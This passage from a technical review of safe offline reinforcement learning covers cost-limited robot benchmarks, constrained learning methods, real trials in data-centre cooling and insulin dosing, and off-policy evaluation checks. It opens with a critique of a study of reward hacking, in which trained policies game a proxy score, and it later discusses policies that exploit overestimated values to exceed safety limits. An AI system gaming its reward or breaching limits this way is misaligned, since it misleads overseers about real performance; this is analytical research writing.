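The abstract includes this result but explains it differently, saying that conservative training makes the answers less varied and increases disagreement among the scoring models. Disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09, but the evidence for less variety is thin because the randomness of the models' word choices was nearly the same at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82). The paper also claims to prove that higher β reduces this randomness, but its derivation leads to the opposite conclusion.

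The main result is also uncertain. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeat runs, and three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The setting β also scaled a penalty in the online stage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline training.

Another problem with the damage measure is that its scaling may explain the least conservative model's low total. The gap was negative for most of the training, so accuracy had outpaced the proxy, although a figure caption describes this as the proxy overestimating performance. In the least conservative run, which had the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, most likely because accuracy started at zero. With the paper's ε of about 0.00000012, a later accuracy of 36% would then be scaled to 3 million. Any correct answers would make the gap hugely negative and add nothing to the damage.

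The study therefore gives a reason to test whether conservative offline training makes later online training safer, but it does not show that conservatism causes reward hacking. A clearer test would repeat each run several times, apply the same online penalty to every model, and compare raw accuracy as well as the proxy score.

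## Simulated robots trained under an explicit cost limit

Li and colleagues left the safety limit out of the objective and relied on the data to keep their robots safe. Most research on offline safety instead uses a constrained Markov decision process, which gives the learner a cost for each recorded step and a limit on the total cost. The robot and driving results below come from simulators, where researchers can run each finished policy and count its violations. The one medical study, on sepsis, relies on estimates from old records.

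### The standard benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the 38-task benchmark that most of this work uses. In 21 tasks, taken from Safety Gymnasium, robots either run under a speed limit or avoid hazards while doing things such as reaching goals and pressing buttons. In eight more, a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" has to move along a corridor or around a circle without leaving a safe region. The other nine are driving tasks, with costs for collisions and for leaving the road.

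To produce the records, the researchers trained many policies by trial and error under different cost thresholds and then thinned out near-duplicate episodes. This left more than 75,000 episodes, with a reward and a cost for every step. Some of the episodes with the highest rewards also have high costs.

Each trained policy then runs in the simulator and receives two scores:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C}{\kappa}$$

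On the reward scale, 0 is the lowest return recorded for the task and 1 is the highest. A policy counts as safe if its average cost score is at most 1.

Liu and colleagues averaged each score over three thresholds: 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other tasks. Averaging makes the test lenient. On the other tasks, a policy with a cost of 15 at every threshold would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Its average of 0.875 would count as safe, although its cost was 50% above the strictest limit.

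### How often each method met the limit

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report the newest comparable results in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. They used 26 of the tasks and stricter cost limits of 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 for the rest. They compared their method, FOCAL, with older methods including FISOR, from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), and LSPC, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

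The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost met the limit.

| Method | How it handles cost | Liu and colleagues, of 38 | Keswani and colleagues, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | Ignores it | 7 | 0 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | Drops episodes over the limit | 31 | Not tested |
| CDT | Predicts actions from a target reward and cost | 21 | 10 |
| CPQ | Treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 20 | 12 |
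| BEAR-Lag | Adjustable price on cost | 14 | Not tested |
| BCQ-Lag | Adjustable price on cost | 8 | 1 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights the recorded situations | 8 | 2 |
| LSPC | Learns a model of safe actions | Not tested | 15 |
| FISOR | Feasibility | Not tested | 26 |
| FOCAL | Feasibility | Not tested | 26 |

In the older comparison, copying the safe episodes met the limit most often, but its average reward score on Safety Gymnasium was 0.34, compared with 0.54 for CDT.

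A policy can also meet the limit by achieving nothing. In the newer comparison, CPQ met the limit on 12 tasks, and its reward score was zero or negative on all of them. FISOR and FOCAL also scored about zero for reward on the two button-pressing tasks, so their perfect safety records include some policies with no practical use.

The two columns cannot be compared directly because their cost limits and tasks differ. Limits still vary between current papers. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a cost limit of 10 on the same 17 tasks for which Keswani and colleagues set a limit of 5.

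### A price that rises until the budget is met

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a *Lagrange multiplier* to existing offline methods. The multiplier λ is a price on cost, like the fixed penalty in the dosing example, but the algorithm adjusts it during training. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - \kappa\big)$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

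$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - \kappa)\big)$$

If the policy's cost is 35, the limit is 20 and the step size η is 0.1, the penalty weight rises by 1.5. The weight keeps rising until the cost falls to 20 and drops if the cost falls further, so the designer only has to state the limit.

In the dosing example, with the very high dose excluded, the penalty would rise to about 27 hours per severe low. At that penalty, the high and medium doses score equally, so the learner may switch back and forth between them. Liu and colleagues' version adjusts the penalty much as a PID controller adjusts insulin.

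If the policy can choose at random, the best solution under an average risk limit of 2% is to give the high dose to about 18% of patients and the medium dose to the rest. This produces an average of 15.4 hours in range, slightly more than the medium dose alone, with an average risk of 2%. But the patients given the high dose would each face a risk of about 8%, even though the multiplier has worked correctly, because the limit applies only to the average.

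A learner that can run trials can measure the safety cost used to set the penalty, but an offline learner has to estimate it from existing data. The very high dose appears in only one record, which shows no harm, so its penalty would wrongly fall to zero.

### Why cost estimates fail where data are thin

Liu and colleagues consider estimating costs accurately the main difficulty for methods based on Q-learning, because a slight underestimate can lead a method to treat a forbidden action as allowed.

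Suppose 100 possible actions each have a true cost of 12, against a limit of 10. If the estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about 16 of these actions will appear to be within the limit. If there is less data and the standard deviation is 8, about 40 will. The learner then picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those that appear to be within the limit, and actions that break the limit often earn more reward.

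On the half-cheetah task with a speed limit, BCQ-Lag earned a reward score of 1.05, higher than any recorded episode, but incurred 18 times the permitted cost. The policy actually earned that reward, so comparing predicted with actual reward could make it look sound. If it exceeded the limit because its cost was underestimated, as Liu and colleagues' account suggests, only comparing predicted with actual cost would reveal the error.

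The standard precaution of taking the lower of two value estimates, as in the sedation study, is cautious for reward, but applied to cost it makes a dangerous action look safer. FOCAL therefore uses the lower of two reward estimates and the higher of two cost estimates.

Xu, Zhan and Zhu point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that staying close to the data can also conflict with the cost limit when the data contain unsafe actions. BEAR-Lag has one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data. In their experiments, the two multipliers rose alternately, each counteracting the other, until the reward hardly influenced the policy. Deleting the unsafe episodes removes the conflict, but it also removes high-reward steps that might be safe as part of a different episode.

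### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) drops the requirement to match the data and uses the cost estimate to block unfamiliar actions. It has three steps.

1. A neural network learns which actions are typical of the records in each state. The algorithm then fits the cost estimate Q_c to the data while pushing it up for unfamiliar actions that the policy proposes:

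$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c - \text{target})^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

Here ν produces the unfamiliar actions. The weight α stops growing once their estimated cost exceeds 1.5 times the limit.

2. The reward estimate Q_r counts future reward only from actions whose estimated cost is within the limit l:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le l\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big]$$

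3. The policy maximises the same product of indicator and reward estimate, so a blocked action is worth zero.

This one rule covers both known dangers and gaps in the data. It works only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. In the glucose task the reward was always zero or below, so giving blocked doses a value of zero would make them look better than every permitted dose. A designer would first have to shift the rewards so that none were negative.

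Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, using total joint force as the cost to prolong motor life. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one with higher reward. CPQ achieved higher reward than the multiplier methods and stayed within the cost limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because it had misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

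CPQ was much less reliable on the larger benchmark. Its cost reached 12.5 times the limit on one button-pressing task. On the driving tasks its cost was almost zero, but its reward was below that of any recorded episode. Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward, to imitate lucky outcomes in real data. After this change, CPQ's reward on Safety Gymnasium fell sharply and its cost rose.

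### Learning where violations are still avoidable

A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall ten metres away has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) call such a state unrecoverable in *Beyond Hard Constraints*. Feasibility methods first learn which states are recoverable, then decide where to pursue reward.

FOCAL gives every recorded state a number h(s), equal to −1 if the state has no cost and 25 if it has one. The value of a state is the worst number that the robot will meet from there under the best possible policy:

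$$V_h(s) = \min_\pi \max_t\, h(s_t)$$

A state is *feasible* if this value is zero or less. Because the formula takes a maximum instead of a sum, no number of safe steps can offset one violation.

FOCAL estimates the value from the data by working backwards. The target for a recorded state and action is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}$$

With γ at 0.99, a safe state one step before an unavoidable violation gets a value of about 24.7. The value shrinks with each step further back and turns negative after about 324 steps, so the method would class any earlier state as feasible. If violations scored 1 instead of 25, the value would turn negative after 69 steps.

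The formula uses the safest action in each state, but a search over all actions would tend to select those whose danger the learner underestimates. FOCAL therefore uses only recorded actions. It fits V_h with a loss that penalises values above an action's estimated danger nine times as heavily as values below it, which pulls V_h towards the safest actions in the data.

FOCAL then trains the policy by adjusting recorded actions towards higher estimated reward in feasible states and towards lower estimated danger in infeasible states, where it ignores reward. A further term keeps both adjustments small. No single step trades reward against danger, so the method doesn't need a weight to balance the two. FOCAL also skips steps where the robot took an apparently unsafe action in a feasible state.

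When the policy runs, it generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that look infeasible and takes the one with the highest estimated reward from the rest. If none remains, it takes the least dangerous candidate. This check resembles the glucose shield but is part of the policy. The policy also varies its candidates less when danger is near. On one navigation task, this lowered the cost score to 0.80, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 when the variation was fixed.

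### How often the feasibility estimate is wrong

Keswani and colleagues checked the estimates against what happened later in each test episode. On three tasks, between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation had been classed as feasible. Later mistakes by the policy account for some of these errors, since the robot can fail to recover from a recoverable state. The researchers say that FOCAL does not guarantee safety at individual states.

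The car-circling task shows that a low average cost does not rule out violations. Its cost is 0.00 in the main results, but the error rates in the separate check imply that a violation was still to come at about 16% of steps.

The feasibility estimate also depends on having records near the boundary. When Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL on only the 20% of episodes with the lowest cost, it had no violations on the three tasks tested. But the hopper's reward score fell from 0.83 to 0.27 and the ant's from 0.81 to 0.46, while the half-cheetah's barely changed. Li and colleagues had deleted unsafe steps to keep their robots safe, but some unsafe records are useful to FOCAL because they show where the danger begins.

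### Average budgets and hard limits

FOCAL learns from a limit that applies at every step, but the benchmark scores only its average total cost per episode. In a 1,000-step episode, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, a limit of 10 allows the robot to be unsafe 1% of the time. As in the ventilator example, the robot could have the same average if it were unsafe throughout one episode in 100 and safe in the rest.

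The usual test would probably miss such episodes. A set of 20 test episodes has an 82% chance of containing none, and even 60 episodes, the total across three training runs, have a 55% chance.

Averaging across training runs can also hide failures. FOCAL's cost score on one navigation task was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs. Costs cannot be negative, so one run must have scored about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, and the other two almost zero. Averaging across tasks can hide failures too. The method in *DexDICE* (2026), which learns from a few examples of safe and of high-reward behaviour, kept the average cost within the limit in all three groups of benchmark tasks, but on only 31 of the 38 individual tasks.

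A limit on average harm works well when harm accumulates gradually, as with motor wear in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because using less force later can offset a little extra force now. It works poorly for low blood oxygen, since an hour of good oxygen for one patient does not repair the damage to another.

Brahmanage and Kumar combine the two kinds of limit by tracking how much of the budget remains. With remaining budget δ, the policy may take only actions for which

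$$Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$$

where Q*_C is the lowest expected future cost after that action. After a step with cost c, the simplest update sets the budget to (δ − c)/γ. With a budget of 10, a cost of 1 and γ of 0.99, the new budget is about 9.1.

This works when actions have predictable results but can fail when they don't. Suppose an action has a 10% probability of leading to an unavoidable cost of 50 and otherwise has no cost. Its expected cost is 5, so it is permitted under a budget of 10, but in the 10% of cases that lead to the cost of 50, no permitted action remains. Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update in unpredictable settings, which restores the guarantee on the expected cost, although a single episode can still exceed the budget.

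### Returning to the old policy

The methods above produce a policy even when the data are too thin to show that it is safe. *Safe policy improvement*, the approach behind the paediatric ECMO system, changes the old policy only where the evidence is strong enough. Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extended this idea to several objectives at once. The user can weight the objectives in any way, but the new policy π must, with high probability, do about as well as the old policy π_b on every one of them:

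$$P\big(J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta \ \text{ for every objective } k\big) > 1-\delta$$

Here ζ is a small tolerance and δ is the accepted chance of failure. One of their two methods also restricts the policy in each state x by

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x) - \pi_b(a\mid x)\big| \le \epsilon$$

where e(x, a) is an error bound that shrinks as records accumulate. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the policy moves probability from a common action with an error bound of 0.1 to another action. If the second action's bound is 0.5, the policy can move up to 17 percentage points. If the bound is 2, it can move fewer than 5. Without good evidence, the policy therefore stays almost the same as the old one.

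Satija and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids with pits, where one reward favoured reaching a goal quickly and another penalised time in the pits. A policy failed if it did worse than the old one on either objective. Their results separate the two failures in this report:

- A learner that maximised a weighted sum of the rewards failed often, however much data it had. Better estimates could not correct an objective that allowed one goal to be traded for the other.
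- A learner that checked each objective separately, but trusted its estimates, failed often with few records and less often with more.
- The methods that also allowed for uncertainty generally kept failures below the chosen 10% at every amount of data, although a looser ε led to more failures.

Another experiment used the AI Clinician's setup with records from 20,954 sepsis patients. One reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the other subtracted 10 for each treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data for that patient state. Because this penalty depends on how often a treatment appears in the data, the experiment does not test a physiological limit.

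With all the weight on survival, the ordinary learner had an estimated survival score of 97.7, compared with 64.8 for the clinicians, but its penalty for rare treatments was 27.6, about double the clinicians' 13.6. The constrained policy scored close to the clinicians, with 66.1 for survival and a penalty of 13.4. With equal weights, its survival score rose to 86.8 and its penalty fell to 2.5. It recommended vasopressors in 93 of the 722 states where clinicians usually gave none, compared with 562 for the policy trained on survival alone.

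Satija and colleagues also set both weights to zero, which left the objective with no content, much like Li and colleagues' zero rewards. The ordinary learner's estimated survival score fell to −89. The constraints prevented this drop, and the constrained policy scored 67.7, slightly above the clinicians. The records behind these estimates may be confounded, and the researchers warn that the policies are not ready for use in intensive care.

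Comparing the new policy with the old one is also a weakness, because the new policy can repeat clinicians' unsafe habits and still pass. Satija and colleagues describe an extension for fixed limits stricter than what the old policy achieved. It can return "no solution found" when the data cannot support a guarantee.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, apply a similar refusal to the choice of training data. Their method ranks whole episodes by apparent safety, checks 200 random episodes against the cost limit, and looks for a cut-off that keeps unsafe episodes to at most 25% of the selection. It has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection with more than 25% unsafe episodes. It then trains a policy to imitate the selected episodes.

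Policies that imitated whole safe episodes met the cost limit on 12 of 15 benchmark tasks, while those that imitated safe segments met it on only two. Haroon and Fleming argue that avoiding a hazard takes many steps, so selecting segments breaks up the behaviour that keeps the robot safe.

CDT exceeded the limit on eight navigation tasks even when asked for a fifth of the permitted cost, but it stayed within the limit after training on a certified selection of the data. The paper's own policies met the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, although its method could certify the data on only four. The certificate covers the share of unsafe episodes in the training data, so even on those four tasks it does not guarantee that the trained policy will stay within the limit.

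## Offline-trained controllers tested on real equipment and patients

Few offline-trained policies have been tested outside simulations and logged data. When one is tested on real equipment or patients, researchers can observe the reward it earns and the harm it causes, instead of estimating both from decisions made by others.

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that advised the operators of coal-fired power stations. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the same research group gave a policy direct control of a data centre's cooling. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), hospital patients received insulin doses that a policy recommended and a physician approved.

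| | Power stations | Data centre | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted on the policy's output | Human operators | The program itself | Physicians, who could reject a dose |
| Other restraints | Operators' judgement | Ordinary controllers on the remaining units at first; smoothed commands | Doses between 1 and 40 units |
| Length of test | One to two hours each | Over 2,000 hours in total | Up to five days for each of 16 patients |
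| Breaches of limits | No separate count | None observed | No severe lows |

### Advice to power-station operators

DeepThermal recommended settings for controls such as the valves that feed air to the burning coal. It learned from one to two years of operating logs for each station. Its reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and cuts in nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. It tracked breaches of load, pressure and temperature limits separately from the reward, and used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust how heavily they counted during training.

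The system added these costs together, using weights chosen by experts, and compared the total with a single threshold. A drop in temperature breaches could therefore offset a rise in pressure breaches.

The policy trained partly on a simulator fitted to the same logs. To limit the damage from simulator errors, Zhan and colleagues discarded simulated steps whose predictions changed a lot when they added slight noise to the inputs. They also reduced the reward for settings that rarely appeared in the logs. They did not raise the safety cost of those settings, so a dangerous setting with a wrongly low cost would still look just as safe.

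In the published tests at two power stations, the largest rise in efficiency above the starting value ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. A lasting gain of half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But efficiency fluctuates anyway, so comparing the best reading with the first one favours the policy. The tests also had no matching period without the policy's advice.

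The paper states that all four stations using the system operated safely, but it gives no separate figures for the pressure, load or temperature limits. It also doesn't report how often operators departed from the system's advice, so the operators' contribution to safety is unknown.

### Direct control of a data centre

The data-centre policy controlled the cooling in two server rooms that host a large Chinese video-sharing site. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units that blow chilled air into "cold aisles" between the server racks. Every five minutes the policy set each unit's fan speed and the opening of its cold-water valve. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power by 27%.

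The main safety limit was a cold-aisle temperature of 25°C. Unlike DeepThermal, this system had no separate cost signal, and the limit entered the reward as a penalty:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum f^3 - \beta_2\sum \ln\!\big(1+e^{T-25}\big) - \beta_3\sum o - \beta_4\sum \ln\!\big(1+e^{L-\rho_L}\big)$$

Here f is a unit's fan speed, o is its valve opening, T is a cold-aisle reading, and L is the temperature of the air leaving a unit, which has its own threshold, ρ_L. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive. Zhan and colleagues set each weight β so that its term averaged 1 in the logs.

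The paper does not make clear whether the reward uses temperatures in degrees or the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before training, and the strength of the penalty depends on which it uses. Suppose every cold-aisle reading in the logs was 22°C. If the reward uses degrees, warming the whole room to 26°C would raise the temperature penalty from 1 to 27, while stopping every fan would improve the reward by only 1, so overheating the room would never increase the total reward. If it uses the rescaled values, the same warming would raise the penalty only to about 1.08, and slowing the fans by less than 3% would offset the increase.

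Even when calculated in degrees, the penalty adds up readings across the room, so it does less to prevent a single hot spot. With 40 sensors, one reading of 26°C would add only 0.65 to the penalty.

The learner applied pessimism by penalising departures from the recorded settings, as the sedation policies did. It also trained two models of the room, one predicting forwards in time and one backwards, and penalised settings for which the models' predictions disagreed.

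The researchers observed no violations of the temperature limit during the tests, which ran from January to December 2024. For each kilowatt-hour the servers used, the cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy than under the PID controllers that normally ran them. The paper also reports no breaches of other operating constraints, but it does not give separate results for the temperature of the air leaving the units.

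*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites this result as an energy saving from offline learning in a production data centre. The figure covers only the units in the server rooms, not the plant that chills their water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the valves slightly wider, which could have shifted some of the cooling work to that plant. A large shift is unlikely, because the water temperature and pump speed stayed steady when the policy took over all the units. The study does not report the chillers' energy use.

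The season may also have affected the comparison, because the main PID figures come from May and the full-control runs from late October and November. But relative energy use was also clearly lower just after the policy took over than just before, so season cannot explain the whole saving.

### What kept the servers cool

The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. Until then, PID controllers ran the remaining units and could compensate for some of the policy's mistakes. The longest continuous test lasted 14 days but used only four units. The full-control runs in the main comparison total about 79 hours across the two rooms, so the policy worked alone for far less time than the headline figure of 2,000 hours suggests.

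Those full-control runs show that the policy could keep the rooms cool without PID units running beside it. However, the PID controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25°C in their 14-day test, so staying below that temperature does not show that the policy was safer than PID control.

The researchers also screened the policies before connecting them to the equipment, using estimates from the logs and checks of the settings each policy would have chosen. Once a policy was in control, each command was the average of its latest five outputs. This averaging prevents abrupt changes but slows the response to an emergency. If the policy's output suddenly jumped to full fan speed, the fan would make a fifth of the change at once and take another 20 minutes to complete it. The researchers did not test the policy without this averaging, and they describe no fallback controller to take over if a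 room became too hot.

Much of the savings probably came from coordinating the units and using slower fans with more cold water. The savings do not seem to have come from running the rooms closer to the limit, since the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the policy than under PID in a two-day comparison. The reward and the limit therefore conflicted little, so the trial is weaker evidence of what would happen if they conflicted more.

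A harder test used a small rig with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a temperature limit of 22°C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads. The group's policy never exceeded the limit. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, saved energy but let the temperature rise above the limit.

The published results do not show whether CQL received the reward it had predicted, so the heat penalty may have been too small or CQL may have inaccurately predicted the effects of its settings.

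A controller that runs for 2,000 hours without a violation could still have a true rate of about 13 violations a year. The test might also have missed the conditions most likely to cause one, such as a failed pump or a broken sensor, and more hours of normal operation would not test those conditions.

### Insulin doses for 16 patients

Wang and colleagues trained their policy on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They used a neural network to predict each patient's glucose and trained the policy on those predictions. They also trained the policy to imitate the clinicians' doses, which made it less likely to depart far from normal practice.

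The reward scored each glucose reading from −1 to 1. The printed formula would give −1 at every level from 70 mg/dL upwards, apparently because of a misplaced bracket. With the bracket in its usual place, the score peaks near 112 mg/dL and falls to −1 at about 219. Below the peak, it falls to about 0 at 70 and drops to −1 at anything lower. A dangerous reading of 40 therefore gets the same score as one of 69 or 220, and the reward includes no separate limit on severe lows.

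Before treating anyone on the policy's advice, the researchers found that patients whose recorded doses were close to the policy's had better glucose control. Gottesman and colleagues had shown in sepsis that this kind of agreement can be misleading. Specialists who compared treatment plans without knowing their source also preferred the policy's plan to the treating physician's in about 65% of cases, but they were predicting how it would have worked for patients who had received different treatment.

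In the 2022 trial, 16 patients admitted to a Shanghai hospital to improve their glucose control received doses based on the policy's recommendations. A physician reviewed the recommendations twice a day.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (finger-prick tests) | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 37.5% | 13.6% |
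| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The extra time in range came almost entirely from less time with high glucose, and time below range hardly changed. This is clear because the trial measured low glucose separately, even though the reward combined the goals of avoiding high and low glucose.

The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the policy did better than physicians would have done. The patients also ate standard hospital meals, and their glucose would probably have improved under ordinary care. The sample-size calculation appears to assume that clinicians adjusting insulin would lower average glucose by about 45 mg/dL, which matches the drop in the trial.

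Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations overall and rejected the rest, so the results reflect both the policy and the physicians' judgment. If the rejected doses included the most dangerous ones, the policy alone would have produced worse results than those in the table. Wang and colleagues do not analyze what the rejected doses would have done.

None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycemia, defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help. By the bound from the dosing example, this result is compatible with a risk as high as 17% per patient over a similar stay. The trial also excluded people with planned surgery or acute complications such as ketoacidosis, whose insulin needs can change quickly.

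### Randomised trials of other dosing programs

Random assignment removes the confounding found in hospital records, where the severity of a patient's illness can influence which treatment they receive. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomised 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals, including the one where Wang and colleagues ran their trial. For five days, one group received insulin doses recommended by a program and the other received doses set by senior physicians.

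Patients in the program's group spent 76.4% of the time in range, against 73.6% in the physicians' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The program therefore met the trial's standard of being no more than 6 points worse, but the trial did not show that it was better. Patients spent 3.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with the program and 3.1% with the physicians, and no patient in either group had a severe low.

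Ying and colleagues tested a different program from Wang and colleagues', so their study is not the follow-up that Wang and colleagues had called for. For the program's design, they cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That system predicts insulin doses with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and does not use reinforcement learning. It has no long-term reward to maximise, so it cannot exploit an inflated value estimate or cross a limit to increase its reward. A good result for such a program is therefore little evidence of whether a reinforcement learner would avoid either failure.

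Physicians adopted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. Overrides therefore could have directly changed only a few doses, although the eight rejections could still have prevented a rare harm.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, cautions that "AI-assisted" covers many kinds of program. A planned 400-patient trial, registered as *AI-guided insulin dosing for hospitalized adults with type 2 diabetes*, will also test a neural network that predicts doses, not a reinforcement learner.

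Another trial set a separate standard for low glucose. In *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 119 adults with type 2 diabetes to receive mealtime doses set by either an algorithm under a physician's supervision or physicians alone. The median time in range was 72.4% with the algorithm and 71.2% with physicians alone. The median time below 54 mg/dL was zero in both groups, which met the requirement that the algorithm add no more than 2 percentage points to that time.

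That requirement was loose, since the American Diabetes Association recommends keeping total time below 54 mg/dL under 1%. A median is also a poor way to detect rare harm. If five of the 59 patients in the algorithm's group had spent hours at a dangerously low level and the rest had spent none, the median would still have been zero.

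## How to detect a policy that exploits the data

Before a trial on real equipment or patients, developers have only the recorded data, but several tests can still show that a predicted reward is probably false. The table lists the tests in order of use, because the early ones take little effort and a bad result in one of them makes later scores hard to interpret.

| Test | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
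| Support | Actions and states with few similar records | Bias in well-covered data |
| Overlap | Scores that depend on a handful of patients | Groups of patients who never received the treatment |
| Plausibility and reruns | Impossible values; policies that depend on arbitrary choices | Moderate errors that recur in every run |
| Control policies | Scoring methods that favour bad policies | Errors that only a trained policy would find |
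| Data processing | Events that averaging created or erased | Faults in the original records |

### Looking for similar records

The simplest support test counts how often clinicians took the recommended action in the same state. ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from the Boston hospital's records, requires more than 20 records to estimate an action's effects. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) report in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* that only 2,238 of the benchmark's 17,825 state-action pairs, about one in eight, meet this requirement.

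The test should cover the whole course of treatment, because a series of ordinary doses can lead to an unfamiliar state. Alif and colleagues calculate the chance that a simulated patient ever receives an action with too few records. This chance does not depend on assumptions about what happens after such an action, because every step before the first one is well recorded. It was 13% for one unrestricted learned policy, 48% for the clinicians' own policy and 99% for random treatment. As the clinicians' result shows, a policy that fails this test is not necessarily bad, but its results cannot be predicted from the records.

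Counting works only if states repeat, and exact combinations of continuous measurements rarely do. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, instead measures the average distance from a state s and action a to the k closest records:

$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi_j \rVert$$

Here φ combines the standardised measurements and the action into one list of numbers, 𝒩ₖ is the set of closest records, and k is 10. A developer could calculate this score for clinical decisions held back from training, then flag any recommendation that lies farther from the data than 99% of them. Wanjari calculates the distances in advance for recorded decisions only, which is enough for training but leaves the policy's final recommendations unchecked.

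Distance also depends on the choice of units and variables. Two patients can look close because they match on 40 measurements, even if they differ on the one that determines how they respond to the drug. The density classifier that Yan and colleagues used for sepsis treatment also relies on a measure of similarity.

Another warning sign is disagreement between models trained on different samples of the records. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) trained a group of sepsis models this way in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a typical patient who died, the models' uncertainty increased as the patient deteriorated. The researchers attribute this partly to how rare such states are in the data.

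Agreement between value estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement, because similar models can share an error. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) filters treatments by the gap between two value estimates trained towards the same targets. The paper warns that this gap is neither a calibrated measure of uncertainty nor a probability of safety. If the gap is too large for every candidate treatment, the system chooses among all of them without the filter.

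### Overlap and effective sample size

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's return from data that another policy produced. One common method, importance sampling, keeps each patient's recorded return but changes how much it counts. Patient n has the weight

$$w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where π is the new policy and π_b is the clinicians' policy. The estimated value is the average of each patient's weight times their return. If the recorded treatment would be twice as likely under the new policy, the patient counts double. If the new policy always chooses one action in each state, a single disagreement with the clinician reduces the patient's weight to zero.

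The *effective sample size* measures how many patients the estimate really depends on:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

When all patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of patients. If one of 100 patients has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, it is only 3.9. In the dosing example, where each patient gets one decision, the effective sample size for a dose is the number of records with that dose, which is 49 for high and 1 for very high.

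The number of patients whose entire treatment matches the policy falls quickly as treatments get longer. Suppose a policy that recommends one action per state matches the clinicians at 60% of steps, and each stay lasts 13 steps. If matches at different steps are independent, the chance of matching throughout a stay is 0.6¹³, or about 0.13%. About 25 of the 19,275 sepsis patients studied by Gottesman and colleagues would then match.

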